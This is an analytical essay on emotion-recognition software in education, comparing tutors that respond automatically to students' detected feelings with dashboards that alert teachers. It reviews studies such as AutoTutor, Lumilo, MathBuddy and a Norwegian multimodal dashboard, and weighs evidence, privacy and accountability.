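Whether the objection succeeds depends on what school is for. If a sympathetic remark is only a means to learning algebra, a trial can settle whether the software's remarks work. But if being cared for by adults is part of what children should get from school, better test scores can't make up for losing it. A designer can avoid much of the problem by leaving out the sympathy. Affective AutoTutor's response to confusion begins "Some of this material can be confusing", which is true whoever says it. The next line is a problem because it says the tutor is "sure you will get it", when the program has no such confidence in anyone.

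### Someone has to answer for the result

Suppose software gives the girl easier problems for a month because it keeps misreading her frown, and she falls behind. Her parents will want an explanation and a remedy, and perhaps an apology. A teacher who made that decision can explain his reasons, admit the mistake and correct it. A program can't do these things in the sense that matters to the parents. On this argument, a person should decide any response that could harm a student, because only a person can answer for it afterwards.

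On this argument, a named person must have enough knowledge and authority to explain the system's behaviour and stop it, but nobody has to approve every response. The head teacher who bought the software and the company that wrote the rule can answer for what it does, as a school answers for a faulty minibus. They may even be better able to explain what happened than a teacher would be, because software can keep an exact record of each reading and response, while a teacher may not remember why he spoke to one child months earlier.

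Requiring a teacher's approval can also shift blame onto the teacher unfairly. If the system produces about one alert a minute and a tired teacher approves every suggestion, she becomes responsible for decisions she didn't really make. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame when the system fails, although they had little control over it.

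The argument for requiring a human decision is stronger when a response has lasting effects, such as moving a student to a lower set. It is also stronger when the software learned its responses from data, because then nobody wrote the rule and perhaps nobody can explain it. It is much weaker for a single hint that the student can ignore.

### What speaks for an automatic response

Richard Tong, then chief architect at the teaching software company Squirrel AI Learning, gave the most practical objection to relying on teachers. In an IEEE Spectrum article printed in March 2020, he commented on a Hong Kong system that reads emotions from classroom video and gives teachers readouts for each student and the whole group. Its developers had tried it with toddlers in Japan and university students in Hong Kong. "Teachers are overwhelmed already," Tong said, and he thought they had neither the time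 nor the training to read analytical reports on individuals. He preferred to use emotion recognition in AI tutors that would work with students one to one and adjust their own teaching, with the human teacher as a kind of head coach.

Tong's employer had an interest in selling tutors, but his point about time is hard to dismiss. It applies mostly to reports that take effort to read, and less to a mark on a seating plan that only shows the teacher where to look. Having an automated tutor respond also doesn't make the readings more accurate. The Hong Kong system often reported anger or sadness when students were only concentrating, and Tong said his company had similar problems in its own experiments. He also said his plan needed "a much more capable AI" than existed at the time. Language models have since made it far easier to build a tutor that can hold a conversation, but they don't solve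 the problem of misread frowns.

Software can also respond immediately. GazeTutor reacted after a student had looked away from the tutor and the picture for five seconds. A teacher who reaches the desk ten minutes later may find that the feeling has passed. Software can respond to thirty students at once, and it works at home in the evening, when there is no teacher to alert. But a fast response can be a drawback when students are confused, because they often learn by working their way out of confusion. Software would also respond to all of the roughly 43 false alarms in a lesson at the looser threshold, many of which a busy teacher would have missed or ignored.

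A third consideration is privacy from the teacher. A student may not want her teacher to know that his lesson bored her, and he may find it hard to forget when he marks her essay. If the software responds only by showing her a different problem on her own screen, he need never know. This works only if the software deletes its reading of her emotions afterwards, or at least keeps it where no teacher can look it up. It also doesn't help a student who objects to being monitored at all.

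Some specialists see automatic response as the more suitable use. D'Mello advises against judging students or teachers by measures of engagement, and thinks these measures are best used to improve learning software, either by helping designers find where students lose interest or by helping the software re-engage students as they work. On this view, software can still respond automatically to readings that may be wrong, as long as a mistaken response does little harm.

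### Trials of tutors that respond to feelings

The original AutoTutor already adapted to what students knew, so the trial of Affective AutoTutor tested the effect of also responding to their feelings. *A Time for Emoting* (2010), the first report of the experiment, describes how the software looked for boredom, confusion and frustration in the conversation and in students' faces and large body movements, then adjusted the tutor's words, tone of voice and facial expression.

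The gain for beginners in the second session was clearest in deeper understanding. D'Mello and colleagues add that learning gains grew from one session to the next with the affective tutor and levelled off with the plain one. Learners who had used the affective tutor were also better at applying what they had learned to new problems on later tests.

Encouragement plausibly helps struggling beginners and, as in the first session, holds back students who already know a good deal. In the decision rule, the same encouragement has a higher *C* for a confident student. But two levels of knowledge and two sessions gave four chances for a difference to appear, so the result needs to be repeated before anyone designs a tutor around it. The trial also can't show how students would react to the same phrases after a term.

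Another limitation is that the experiment tested detection and response together. The affective tutor might have worked just as well if it had offered encouragement at random moments. The trial of UNC-ITSPOKE, the spoken physics tutor, addressed this problem by giving one of its two comparison groups the extra explanations at random points in the conversation. The differences in learning were not significant, so the trial gave no firm evidence that timing the explanations by detection worked better than timing them at random.

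#### Tutors that follow the eyes

Gaze-reactive tutors look for inattention, which often comes before boredom. One of them, GazeTutor, gave blunt messages such as "Snap out of it" and "I'm over here you know". In a test, 48 learners each studied four biology topics, some with the gaze responses and some without. The messages brought learners' eyes back to the lesson, although the effect faded over time. With the gaze responses, learners scored higher on questions that required deeper reasoning, but did not report being more motivated or engaged.

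The average hid large differences by scholastic aptitude. According to D'Mello and colleagues, learners with high aptitude gained substantially from the gaze responses and those with average aptitude gained a little, while those with low aptitude learned somewhat less than they did without the responses. This is roughly the reverse of what happened with AutoTutor, where the learners who knew least benefited. The results don't contradict each other, because aptitude is different from prior knowledge and a scolding is different from an encouraging word, but they make it hard to predict who will benefit from the next system.

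An automatic response can also teach students the wrong habit. D'Mello describes software that used eye movements to estimate when a reader's mind had wandered, then asked a factual question about that page. This reduced the resulting gaps in comprehension in some cases, but it also encouraged readers to scan for keywords. The researchers replaced the factual questions with requests to explain the text in one's own words, and the software scored these explanations and gave feedback. Readers who used that version remembered more a week later than equivalent control groups did.

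GuruTutor, another biology tutor, took this approach into schools. In *Automated gaze-based mind wandering detection during computerized learning in classrooms*, 135 high-school students used it in their own classroom with inexpensive commercial eye trackers. The trackers recorded gaze successfully in 85% of sessions. Within those sessions, they followed both eyes 75% of the time and at least one eye 95% of the time, which is encouraging because teenagers move about in class.

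The researchers then designed responses for the tutor to give. Hutt, Krasich and colleagues (2020), in *A Gaze-Based Attention-Aware Technology to Address Mind Wandering during Learning in Classrooms*, interviewed 25 students and held a focus group with three high-school teachers. They report that the responses reduced mind wandering, based on the detector's predictions before and after each one. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because when the tutor responds to an unusually high score, the next score will usually be lower whether or not the response helped.

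The later study, *Breaking out of the Lab* by Hutt, Krasich and colleagues, compared the system with two control conditions among 287 high-school students in their classrooms. The system's responses included using the student's name, repeating material and asking a question. Students' minds wandered less with the system than in the control conditions. They also remembered more on a delayed test, but only if they had started with little knowledge of the topic and their minds wandered occasionally rather than constantly. This is the strongest evidence from ordinary classrooms that an automatic response can help, though for a narrow group of students and for attention rather than emotion.

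#### Tutors built on language models

Kar, Böss and colleagues (2025), in *MathBuddy*, present a chat tutor for maths that estimates emotion from what a student types and from her face on a webcam. The system reduces everything to positive, neutral or negative. After a positive reading, it instructs the language model to challenge the student, and after a negative one to motivate her. (For neutral readings the paper gives both instructions in different places.)

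The negative group contains boredom, confusion, frustration and fear, so a student who is bored because the work is too easy gets encouragement when she needs a harder problem. D'Mello and colleagues had warned against this kind of simplification because boredom and frustration, though both unpleasant, call for different responses.

MathBuddy's headline result, a gain of 23 percentage points, comes from a test without students. A scoring model compared the tutor's replies with reference replies from a set of recorded conversations. The test used emotions estimated from text alone. The model rated the tutor's reply higher 59% of the time without the emotional instructions and 82% of the time with them. With a longer and more detailed prompt, however, both versions scored 46%.

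In a further test with a smaller language model, adding only the emotion label to the prompt lowered the scoring model's preference for its replies from 28% to 21% with the simple prompt, and from 33% to 12% with the detailed one. The scores recovered, to 37% and 35%, only when the prompt also explained what to do about each emotion.

Kar and colleagues also tried the tutor on 30 people aged 15 to 55, mostly members of the researchers' own university. Each solved one geometry problem and one probability problem, one with the emotional responses switched on and the other with them off, in random order. They didn't know which version came first. They were generally more satisfied with the emotional version. Their positive facial expressions also lasted slightly longer with it, 1.14 seconds on average against 0.93, which was just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The duration of negative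 and neutral expressions didn't differ significantly, and one borderline result out of three is weak evidence. Kar and colleagues also concede that a smile can express frustration.

The participants took a six-question maths test before and after the two sessions, but the paper doesn't compare the scores, so it offers no evidence that anyone learned more. The researchers acknowledge that the study included no children.

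When participants checked the labels afterwards, they judged 57% of the negative readings correct. That is above even the 33% needed for a change of task, but the conditions favoured a high figure. The published figures imply that roughly half of the messages were negative by the participants' own account, compared with the 5% of frustrated readings in the classroom example. People who review labels already on the screen may also accept some doubtful ones.

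Similar systems are appearing quickly. *Decoding Student Minds* (2025) mentions one by Prasad and Kanna that combines signals from the face, speech and body. The paper criticises work on such tutors for not testing how much each signal contributes, which matters if a school wants to know whether the camera is worth having.

The baseline in the MathBuddy study is also weak. *Ensembling Large Language Models to Characterize Affective Dynamics in Student-AI Tutor Dialogues* reports that recent classroom studies of language-model tutors found mixed or even negative effects on learning. A tutor that responds to feelings could do better than the same tutor without that feature and still leave students worse off than ordinary lessons would.

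### Learning the response from teachers

A project built around ASSISTments, the maths platform with fixed hints, planned to combine teachers' judgement with automatic delivery. It began in September 2019 with money from the US National Science Foundation. Baker, who had argued for giving readings to people instead of automating the response, co-led it with two others.

According to the abstract on Grantome, a database of research grants, the work had three phases. First, the software would suggest which students a teacher should observe when she had a free moment, choosing those whose observation would most improve the detector. Teachers would then report how confident they were in their judgements, so that researchers could find out which situations are ambiguous even to people. In the last phase, the researchers would collect teachers' ideas about which response suits which student and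 use them to develop automatic responses. Meanwhile, teachers would receive live reports on their students' feelings, and the software would learn to imitate how the teachers responded. The plan ended with a test in real classrooms.

On their project page, last updated in July 2020, the University of Massachusetts Amherst, the University of Pennsylvania and Worcester Polytechnic Institute call this a "symbiosis between teachers and technology". The three publications listed there are about detecting emotions and estimating what students know. None reports a trial of the automatic responses, which were still to come at that date.

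The plan answers Tong's objection about time, because a teacher's good idea could reach many students at once. It also answers part of the argument from context, since the responses would come from people who know classrooms. But the responses would still be autonomous, because the software would deliver them without anyone deciding whether a particular student should get a particular response that day.

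Technical problems would remain even if the software imitated teachers very well. The researchers planned to use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different responses and learns to favour those that score well. Someone has to choose how responses are scored. If fewer "confused" readings earn a higher score, the program will learn to clear up confusion that would have helped students learn.

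The other problem is that a teacher acts on things the logs don't record. Suppose he gives the girl an easier problem because he knows she slept badly. The software records only two wrong answers, a hint request, a forty-second pause and then an easier problem. It may then learn to give easier problems to well-rested students who have stopped to think.

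## How is a reading put in front of a teacher?

Teachers can follow up a reading only if they notice it and can make sense of it while teaching. This depends largely on design choices, such as whether the reading waits on a screen or interrupts them, and whether it comes with an explanation. Teachers who helped design displays mostly wanted one simple, private symbol per student, backed by evidence they could check. It is less clear whether adding advice makes teachers more likely to act. Most of the displays tested so far report learning, behaviour or group work, so the findings apply only partly to emotion readings.

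### Designing the Lumilo glasses with teachers

The most detailed example is Lumilo, an application for mixed-reality glasses, which lay images over the wearer's view of the room. Holstein, McLaren and Aleven developed it with American middle-school maths teachers and describe the process in *Co-Designing a Real-Time Classroom Orchestration Tool to Support Teacher–AI Complementarity* (2019). The students practise equations in an intelligent tutoring system, and Lumilo uses the system's logs to estimate whether a student is, for example, struggling, idle or misusing the software, but it doesn't estimate emotions.

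The researchers first asked five teachers which superpowers would help them in their job. All five wanted to see students' thought processes and to know who was truly stuck and who was nearly there and needed only a little help. They said raised hands were a poor guide because many of the students who most needed help rarely asked for it. In interviews with ten teachers, the researchers also heard that live notices about frustration would be useful because a teacher could step in before a student became too demotivated.

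Teachers then tried increasingly realistic displays. At first they put on plastic spectacle frames and looked at a picture of a classroom with labels floating above the students' heads. Later they wore a real headset in their own empty classrooms. Finally, the researchers replayed whole lessons in a university computer lab. Each screen replayed, at the original speed, what one real student had done in a 40-minute class, while a teacher walked among the empty seats and said aloud whom they would help and how. Teachers could therefore find the detectors' mistakes before those mistakes affected any student.

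In six further replays, teachers spent more time beside the seats of "students" who had scored poorly on a test before the original lesson. Four teachers observed in seven real classes without the glasses did not, although they said they tried to give most of their time to students who would struggle. The comparison is loose because nobody misbehaves or raises a hand in a replay. But a later experiment in real classrooms found a similar shift of attention, along with better learning.

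### A simple symbol with evidence behind it

Teachers strongly preferred a single symbol above each student's head, because they feared being overloaded during a lesson. When the teacher looks straight at the symbol, a brief explanation appears. If he selects it, a larger panel shows the student's main areas of difficulty and examples of her errors.

For the girl with the fraction problems, the teacher might see a question mark, then a note about repeated errors, then her two wrong answers. He could tell from the answers that she has misread a denominator, or that the software is wrong about her. Holstein and colleagues found that teachers wanted to see the student's own work partly so that they could second-guess the system.

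Evidence is harder to show a teacher for emotion readings than for other readings. A log-based detector can list the events that led to a "frustrated" reading, such as a hint request and a forty-second pause. A camera system could show a clip of the student's face, but the teacher would have to interpret the same ambiguous frown that the software classified, and the school would have to record the student.

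Teachers also asked to see a student's earlier states. If an idle student was struggling five minutes ago, the teacher may suspect that the student has given up, but one who was doing well may just have finished. A sequence of emotion readings could help in the same way, since boredom that follows confusion probably calls for a different response from boredom that was there from the start.

All the teachers wanted to hear about successes as well as problems. They thought a stream of problems would discourage them. They also wanted to praise students who were doing well and spot those who found the work too easy, which gives a use for detecting delight.

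The wording of the label matters too. Teachers had asked to know who was making many careless errors, but when an early prototype showed them such labels, all were strongly uncomfortable with a computer judging a student's motivation. "Frustrated" and "bored" are also judgements about a student's mind, so they may cause similar unease.

Two cases from real classrooms show why a label should leave the cause open. In one, the glasses displayed "Abusing hints?" about a student who the teacher knew was unlikely to do that. The teacher went over and learned that the student was colour-blind and couldn't tell the green "correct" from the red "incorrect". The student was frustrated, but a label saying so would not have revealed the colour-blindness either. In the other case, a normally diligent student had been idle for more than five minutes and turned out to be playing online games. When the teacher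 asked how things were, the student mentioned a break-up at the weekend, and the teacher offered a day off from maths.

Teachers' need to understand a detector depended on what they would do with its output. To detect misuse of the software, they wanted a rule they could explain and justify to the student. To detect students who kept trying without making progress, they were more willing to accept an opaque model if it alerted them sooner, because they would then look and judge for themselves. An emotion reading that only prompts the teacher to check on a student seems closer to the second case, but a teacher who tells a student off for being bored would need to be able to justify doing so.

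### One student or the class, now or later

Lumilo also displays panels, visible only to the teacher, on the classroom's front wall. They list skills that many students have practised but few have mastered, and errors that several students have recently made. In real lessons, teachers found it rarely made sense to address the whole class, since students were working on different problems. They wanted to pick out the handful of students struggling with the same skill, but they couldn't do this quickly with the panels.

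An emotion reading for the whole class, like the one from the Hanoi system, suits a lesson in which everyone is listening to the same explanation. It doesn't single out any student, and errors in reading individual faces may partly cancel out. But the teacher can't use it to decide which student to check on.

Timing involves a similar choice. A live alert gives the teacher a chance to help the girl before she gives up, but he has to interpret it in seconds. A report after the lesson comes too late for that, but it is better for finding faults in the teaching because he has time to look for patterns. If a third of the class had "frustrated" readings on the same problem, he might rewrite it. Holstein and colleagues note that planning a lesson and finding out who needs help now can require radically different displays.

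### A screen to consult or an alert that interrupts

Teachers worried that a display would draw their attention away from their students. This was a main reason they liked the glasses, which keep the information in their line of sight, and seemed to prefer wearable devices to tablets and phones. They also asked for a way to notice what was happening behind them, so the researchers added a soft sound that seems to come from the seat of a student who is misusing the software.

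A vibration on the wrist is another way to reach a teacher who is looking elsewhere. Barreto Luna, Haghighi and colleagues tested this in *Enacting Instructor Attention in Real Time* (2026) with ten people aged 20 to 25, who didn't need teaching experience. Each gave a short prepared lecture under two conditions, with three helpers acting as students. In one, a nearby laptop flashed red and blue until the speaker pressed a key. In the other, a smartwatch vibrated and the speaker tapped it. The participants believed an AI system was monitoring engagement, but a researcher triggered the alerts by hand, seven in each condition.

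| | Laptop | Smartwatch |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to respond | 4.08 seconds | 1.84 seconds |
| Alerts acknowledged correctly | 69 of 70 (98.6%) | 65 of 70 (92.9%) |
| Alerts missed | 1 | 4 |
| Responses to something that was not an alert | 0 | 1 |

All ten participants responded faster on average to the watch than to the laptop, and they rated the task as less demanding with the watch. Four responses to the laptop took more than ten seconds. Most missed watch alerts were vibrations the speaker didn't feel, and the one mistaken response came from confusing an alert with another short vibration.

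The speed advantage is convincing even in such a small sample, but saving two seconds matters little if the teacher needs several minutes to reach the desk. Participants only had to acknowledge an alert, not decide what to do about a student. The vibration was the same every time, so a teacher would still have to look at a display to see which student it concerned. At the looser threshold in the earlier example, the teacher's wrist would buzz about once a minute, usually for a student who was fine. Barreto Luna and colleagues suggest using vibration for urgent, simple alerts and a screen for anything that needs interpretation.

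### Showing data or giving advice

Some displays only show data and leave the teacher to interpret it. Others mark students who seem to have a problem, and some also suggest what to do. Researchers in the Netherlands showed ten primary-school teachers drawings of each kind being used as children worked together at computers. The teachers generally accepted displays that only showed data. They disagreed about the others, largely because they wanted to make the final decision themselves.

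Their answers changed when they imagined a busier classroom. If several groups needed help at once, most of the teachers thought it acceptable to let the software send automatic help for a while, although they would rather have gone to the groups themselves. Teachers who cared about control were willing to use this stopgap as long as they switched it on themselves.

The researchers then tested how advice affected 35 trainee or newly qualified primary teachers working under time pressure. Each teacher saw eight invented situations with data about five pairs of children working on fractions, and had 50 seconds to find the pair in trouble, if there was one. Seventeen teachers saw only the data. The other 18 also saw an exclamation mark beside the pair with the problem and an explanation of why it was there.

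Teachers with the advice were right in 7.5 of the eight situations on average, compared with 6.65 for those without it. They also reported less effort (2.8 against 4.5 on a nine-point scale) and more confidence (7.9 against 6.7 out of 10). An earlier experiment with no time limit found no such differences, which suggests that advice helps mainly when teachers are in a hurry. This is plausible, but it relies on comparing two separate experiments.

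A bigger difficulty in applying this experiment to emotion readings is that its advice was always correct. If four out of five alerts are wrong, a hurried teacher who trusts them will often go to the wrong student, and feeling more confident will make the teacher less likely to notice the mistake.

Advice had a different effect in real lessons. Kasepalu, Chejara and colleagues (2023), in *Studying teacher withitness in the wild*, observed 24 teachers from six Estonian schools while students discussed a question in small groups and wrote a text together. Software recorded the students' speech and typing. The basic display showed who spoke after whom, which words came up and how much each group had written. In the fullest version, a model also estimated how well each group was working together. When the estimate was low, a researcher showed the teacher a sheet of paper with the weakness and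 a suggested response, such as asking a student who was doing nothing what the problem was.

| | No display | Data only | Data, alerts and advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers observed | 24 | 19 | 12 |
| Teachers who intervened | 11 (46%) | 14 (74%) | 4 (33%) |
| Teachers who helped students manage their group work | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Average workload reported (out of 100) | 35.6 | 30.4 | 24.4 |

Teachers intervened most often when they were shown data alone and least often when they were given advice. The differences fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and many teachers took part in more than one condition, so advice they received in one lesson could have influenced how they acted in the next.

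The teachers' reasons for not intervening are more informative than the counts. Four said they would have stepped in if the alert had lasted longer. Four found the suggestions useful but needed time to work out how to use them. One teacher, who received five alerts about two groups, nodded, took notes and carried on reading the students' work. She said later that she would use the information when giving feedback, which is still follow-up, but an observer counting interventions would not have recorded it.

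Advice also seemed to affect the kind of help teachers gave. Three of the four who intervened after receiving it helped students manage their own group work, whereas almost all those who intervened without a display only corrected a mistake or pointed to the right place in the materials. Kasepalu and colleagues found that the fall in workload was clearest in how frustrated and how unsuccessful teachers felt, but part of the overall fall may reflect that these teachers intervened less.

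The teachers who worked on Lumilo grew more interested in advice as the prototypes became more realistic. Early on, they rejected a system that would nudge them to leave students who were doing well. One said that an educator knows when it is time to move on. After the replayed lessons, teachers consistently asked for more explicit recommendations, such as a question that would get a stuck student talking without giving too much away. These results favour advice that teachers can call up when they want it and otherwise ignore.

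### How many alerts, and who decides

During the replays, teachers compared Lumilo's symbols with what students were doing and pointed out where a detector was too sensitive or not sensitive enough. The "struggling" symbol at first depended on how many recent errors a student had made. The researchers revised it to account for students who avoided hints and those who used hints properly but stayed stuck. The question mark glowed brighter the longer a student was stuck, so the teacher could tell a new difficulty from an old one.

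When many students needed help with different things, even accurate alerts from the glasses made teachers more aware of how few students they could reach, and some found it stressful to choose whom to help. The teachers' main proposal was an alert threshold they could adjust during the lesson, so that a chaotic class would produce fewer alerts. After using the glasses in real classes, one teacher also wanted a way to tell the system when an alert was wrong.

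The Estonian teachers' wish for longer-lasting alerts suggests another remedy, which is to alert the teacher only after two "frustrated" readings in a row. If the looser detector from the earlier example made independent errors on the two readings, this would raise the share of correct alerts from about 20% to about 53%. The system would then miss about half of the students who were frustrated both times, and anyone whose frustration passed quickly. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a student who always frowns at fractions will probably be misread twice.

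### Alerts about conversations with a chatbot

A teacher could in principle read everything students type to a chatbot. In *Will It Teach as Intended?*, Riahi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 27 American middle-school teachers what they would want to see, after the teachers had spent about an hour setting up and testing their own chatbots.

In group discussions, teachers said they wanted to know which step of a task each student had reached, who was struggling and what students seemed to understand. They preferred a summary to checking every conversation, with the option of opening a particular one when the system flagged a problem. One teacher expected to rely on the flags. Lumilo works in much the same way, showing a symbol first and the student's work on request. But the teachers were describing what they would like, and none had tried such a display with a class.

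The conversation can be better evidence than an emotion label. If the girl types that she has asked the same thing three times and still doesn't get it, the teacher learns that she is frustrated and why, and he may find that the chatbot is the cause. Riahi and colleagues used a language model to judge whether the teachers' chatbots behaved as instructed, after comparing its ratings with those of two researchers on a sample. Of the 27 chatbots, 19 adequately followed the teacher's rules and only 16 adequately served the stated purpose. One teacher had told a chatbot not to give away the answer, and found that it followed this instruction with one underlying language model but not with another. These results come from the teachers' own test messages, and students might well expose other failures.

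### Who else can see

The teachers who helped design Lumilo said the information they found most useful was also what they least wanted to share with students. They feared sharing it would encourage harmful comparisons, especially at an age when children badly want not to look stupid. Five of eight teachers still wanted to be able to show some information to certain classes. They predicted doing so would motivate high-achieving classes and discourage weaker ones, but the researchers didn't test this.

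Even with a private display, classmates can see whose desk the teacher visits. Several teachers therefore proposed an "Ask the teacher" button that would show a raised hand in the teacher's glasses without other students noticing. Students also wanted private ways to communicate, and one typed secret messages to the teacher into the box meant for equations. A button would also avoid misread faces, because the student decides when to ask for help. It wouldn't help students who won't ask even in private, so it could supplement a detector but not replace it.

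One teacher suggested letting students see and contest what the system had recorded about them, with the teacher reviewing each case. With emotion readings, a student marked as bored could say that she had been concentrating, though a twelve-year-old may dislike learning that the software had labelled her that way.

One teacher interviewed by Riahi and colleagues warned that parents might not want a teacher constantly watching what their child does, even if nobody else sees the screen.

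Lumilo also records where the teacher stands, which students are nearby, what the teacher looks at and how the teacher uses the display, and it sends these logs to a research database. The researchers needed them to study how the glasses affected teachers' attention. A school with access to such logs could see which alerts a teacher ignored, and a teacher who knew this might visit a student just to have a response on record.

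## What do teachers do when a system signals an emotion?

Teachers who receive emotion readings seem to help students more often and to write more about feelings. They also look for readings that confirm what they already suspect, and one teacher in a Norwegian school acted on readings that the students themselves said were wrong. The evidence is thin, because the studies that followed teachers at work had between one and five teachers each, and some rely mostly on what the teachers said afterwards. Teachers may believe that a display led them to the right students, but checking this requires a record of where they went and which students needed them.

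### Changes that researchers could record

In *Investigating the Impact of a Real-time, Multimodal Student Engagement Analytics Technology*, Aslan, Alyuz and colleagues (2019) tested a system that shows a teacher during the lesson which students risk losing interest. One teacher used it with two classes over a semester. They found that it significantly increased scaffolding (temporary help such as a hint or a leading question) and that students were less bored.

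The study was a quasi-experiment, meaning that students weren't randomly assigned to groups. With only two classes, the effect of the technology is hard to separate from other differences between them, such as the time of day or a few disruptive friendships. Suppose two classes of 20 don't use the technology at all, and 10% of the variation in boredom is between classes rather than between classmates. A standard test that treats the 40 students as independent would find a "significant" difference about 26% of the time instead of the intended 5%, because classmates share good and bad lessons. Measuring both classes beforehand reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

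The teacher presumably knew when the technology was in use, and may have helped students more because researchers were watching for that. Even if the technology caused the extra help, the emotion readings may not have mattered much. A teacher would also go round the room if the display picked names at random, and a bored student may perk up whenever an adult stops at her desk. A fair test would need a comparison class with random alerts, like the randomly timed explanations in the UNC-ITSPOKE trial.

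Swidan's 2026 case study, *Responding to AI-generated emotional alerts*, examines how a teacher decides how to respond to alerts. It followed one maths teacher who used a system called Dash4Emotion with eight high-achieving high-school students. The evidence came from lesson videos, the system's logs and stimulated-recall interviews, in which people see a record of what they did and explain what they were thinking.

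Swidan found five recurring patterns in how the teacher used alerts to make decisions. Across them, an alert drew the teacher's attention to a particular student or moment, and the teacher interpreted it alongside what the student was visibly doing and what the problem required. The analysis uses a framework by Gerald Goldin that treats feelings as part of mathematical thinking. Under this framework, a "frustrated" alert means little until the teacher knows which part of the problem the student has reached.

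This is close to what supporters of follow-up hope for, but the conditions were very favourable. A teacher with eight strong students can look at each one's work before deciding what to do, which is often impossible in a class of thirty. Swidan's case study covered a single teacher, so it can't show how often that teacher would have noticed the same moments without alerts. Teachers looking back at their own lessons may also give good reasons for things they did on impulse.

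### Tutors who read the display after the lesson

Online tutors can study a system's emotion estimates after a lesson, when nobody is waiting for a response. In *Emodash*, Ez-zaouia, Tabard and Lavoué (2020) followed five professional language tutors for eight weeks. After teaching by video call, the tutors wrote feedback reports to their learners using a dashboard that estimated the learners' emotions from the video. Each tutor worked with one learner, according to Ez-Zaouia's doctoral thesis, *Dashboard for monitoring students at distance* (2020), which includes the study.

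The tutors wrote more about learners' feelings when they had the dashboard. They also gave more formative feedback, which is advice on how to improve, and less summative feedback, which judges how well the learner has done. This evidence is stronger than interview answers because the researchers could examine the reports themselves. But the study had only five pairs, and it doesn't show that the learners benefited from the changes.

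The additional remarks about feelings came from tutors who were already sensitive to their learners' emotions. This is a problem for schools that hope a dashboard will help the teachers who notice feelings least. A dashboard can show these teachers that a student seems unhappy, but they may still not think it is worth mentioning.

Tutors mostly liked the overview of the lesson, and used the detailed view mainly to navigate the recording. An earlier version combined several sources of data. Ez-Zaouia reports that it proved too complex to explore and interpret in tests with two teachers, so the next version used only the video.

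The tutors also used the dashboard to assess themselves, and took a learner's positive emotions as a sign that the lesson had gone well. This could mislead them, because students sometimes learn more from a lesson that confuses them, and a tutor who plans lessons to produce positive emotions may set work that is too easy. Written reports add another risk, because a tutor may repeat the software's misreading of a learner's face. The learner would then have the error in writing, whereas she would probably forget a tutor mistakenly asking if she was all right.

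### Opinions of a display

Many evaluations only ask teachers what they think of a display. Part of *Affective Teacher Tools*, a 2021 conference paper, is an example. The paper covers two studies with MathSpring, an online tutoring system for middle-school maths. One asked teachers about a report card on students' engagement and feelings, and the other assessed a dashboard that estimates students' feelings from their faces during a lesson.

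The emotions in the report card come from students, who tell MathSpring how frustrated, excited, interested or confident they are and can give their reasons. *Improving User Interface and User Experience of MathSpring Intelligent Tutoring System* (2018), a master's thesis by N. Menon, describes how teachers rated successive versions. Before the developers added a chart of students' emotions to the report on each student, 70% of teachers rated that report very useful and none rated it not useful. Afterwards, 57% rated it very useful and 9% not useful. The chart may not have caused the drop, because the developers changed other things at the same time and different teachers rated the two versions. The groups were also small, with about ten teachers in the later one.

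The teachers' comments are more helpful than the percentages. One wondered what conversation should take place before students use the emotion chart. Another saw potential in the report but wouldn't use it in class because it was unclear and hard to navigate. The thesis concludes that teachers "claim they are ready" to change their teaching plans in response to the information, but nobody had yet checked whether they did.

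Gupta (2020) built the live dashboard described in *Live Performance and Emotional Analysis of MathSpring Intelligent Tutor System Students*. It shows each student as a tile with a name, a picture of a facial expression, the latest topic, and scores for mastery and effort over the last five problems. Software in the student's browser looks for three facial movements and treats a lowered brow as stress, a wrinkled nose as disgust, and raised corners of the mouth as happiness. The images never leave the student's computer, which helps protect privacy.

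Gupta trained the model on posed photographs, and it was best at recognising smiles. Smiles may also be where it misleads teachers most, because people often smile when they are genuinely frustrated. A happy face on a tile could therefore belong to a student who is stuck, and a teacher who trusts it will go to somebody else. The teacher might notice the problem by also checking the mastery score beside the face.

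Gupta then surveyed teachers about how useful they found the dashboard. In *Measuring and Integrating Facial Expressions and Head Pose*, Yu, Gupta and colleagues (2021) also ran a usability study of a related dashboard with teachers, but the students in the videos they collected were undergraduates. Studies like these can show whether teachers understand a dashboard and would like to have it, but not what a teacher does when six students' expressions change at once and another student has his hand up.

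### A trial with wristbands and cameras

The fullest account of teachers using live emotion readings in a school comes from Norway. Possaghi, Vesin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating multi-modal learning analytics dashboard in K-12 education*, studied two classes with 44 students aged 13 or 14. The students worked in pairs for six hours over three days on a recycling project that included programming simulated robots. One teacher and three supporting teachers ran the lessons and used the dashboard during the programming.

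Software estimated eight states for each student. It estimated stress and engagement from wristband signals such as skin conductance, and the others, including happiness, anger and sadness, from laptop cameras. An icon beside each state turned red when the reading looked abnormal. For stress and engagement, the software compared a student's recent readings with her average for the session. For the emotions read from her face, it used the share of the last five minutes she had spent in each.

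The dashboard also marked a pair of students orange when five or six of their combined readings were abnormal, and red when seven or more were. A student who was badly stressed but whose other readings were normal would therefore turn one small icon red and leave her pair unmarked. The display gave no advice. The teacher and researchers consulted during its design had wanted plain signals that let the teacher decide how to respond.

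Possaghi and colleagues interviewed all four adults for one and a half to two hours, held a joint discussion with them after each day, and gave the students a questionnaire. They didn't analyse the sensor data or report a count of which students the teachers visited. The paper's claims that help was evenly distributed around the class and that the dashboard reliably identified disengaged students are based on the teachers' impressions.

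The teachers were enthusiastic. The main teacher said she would still have to walk around, but less, because she knew at once who needed her. A supporting teacher found it useful to know whom to leave alone, since some students don't want an adult checking on them in the middle of a creative phase. A teacher could also compare a struggling student's readings with those of other groups to see whether those groups had the same problem. Two supporting teachers used the readings to start conversations with students about why they were engaged or not.

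The teachers didn't want the system to take over. One pointed out that they still decided how to intervene. The main teacher compared the dashboard to a substitute teacher who is good at reporting how students are doing, but whose observations the regular teacher should double-check.

She also suggested that the readings might help her rearrange the seating and could add to the school's existing records of how children work together. Both uses make a mistake more serious, because a false alarm that changes where a girl sits, or that stays in her file, can affect her for months.

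### Looking for agreement

The main teacher said she wanted to check whether the student blinking red was the one she already suspected of being disengaged. He was, and she took this as a sign that the data were correct. Possaghi and colleagues also say that the dashboard affirmed teachers' intuitions and made them more confident.

Agreement between a teacher's suspicion and the system's signal is weaker evidence than it feels. If the system marks 5 of 20 students red, a teacher who picks a student at random will pick a red one a quarter of the time. She may remember those matches better than the times when the student she was worried about stayed green. The teacher and the system may also make the same mistake, since both can misread a blank face as a lack of interest.

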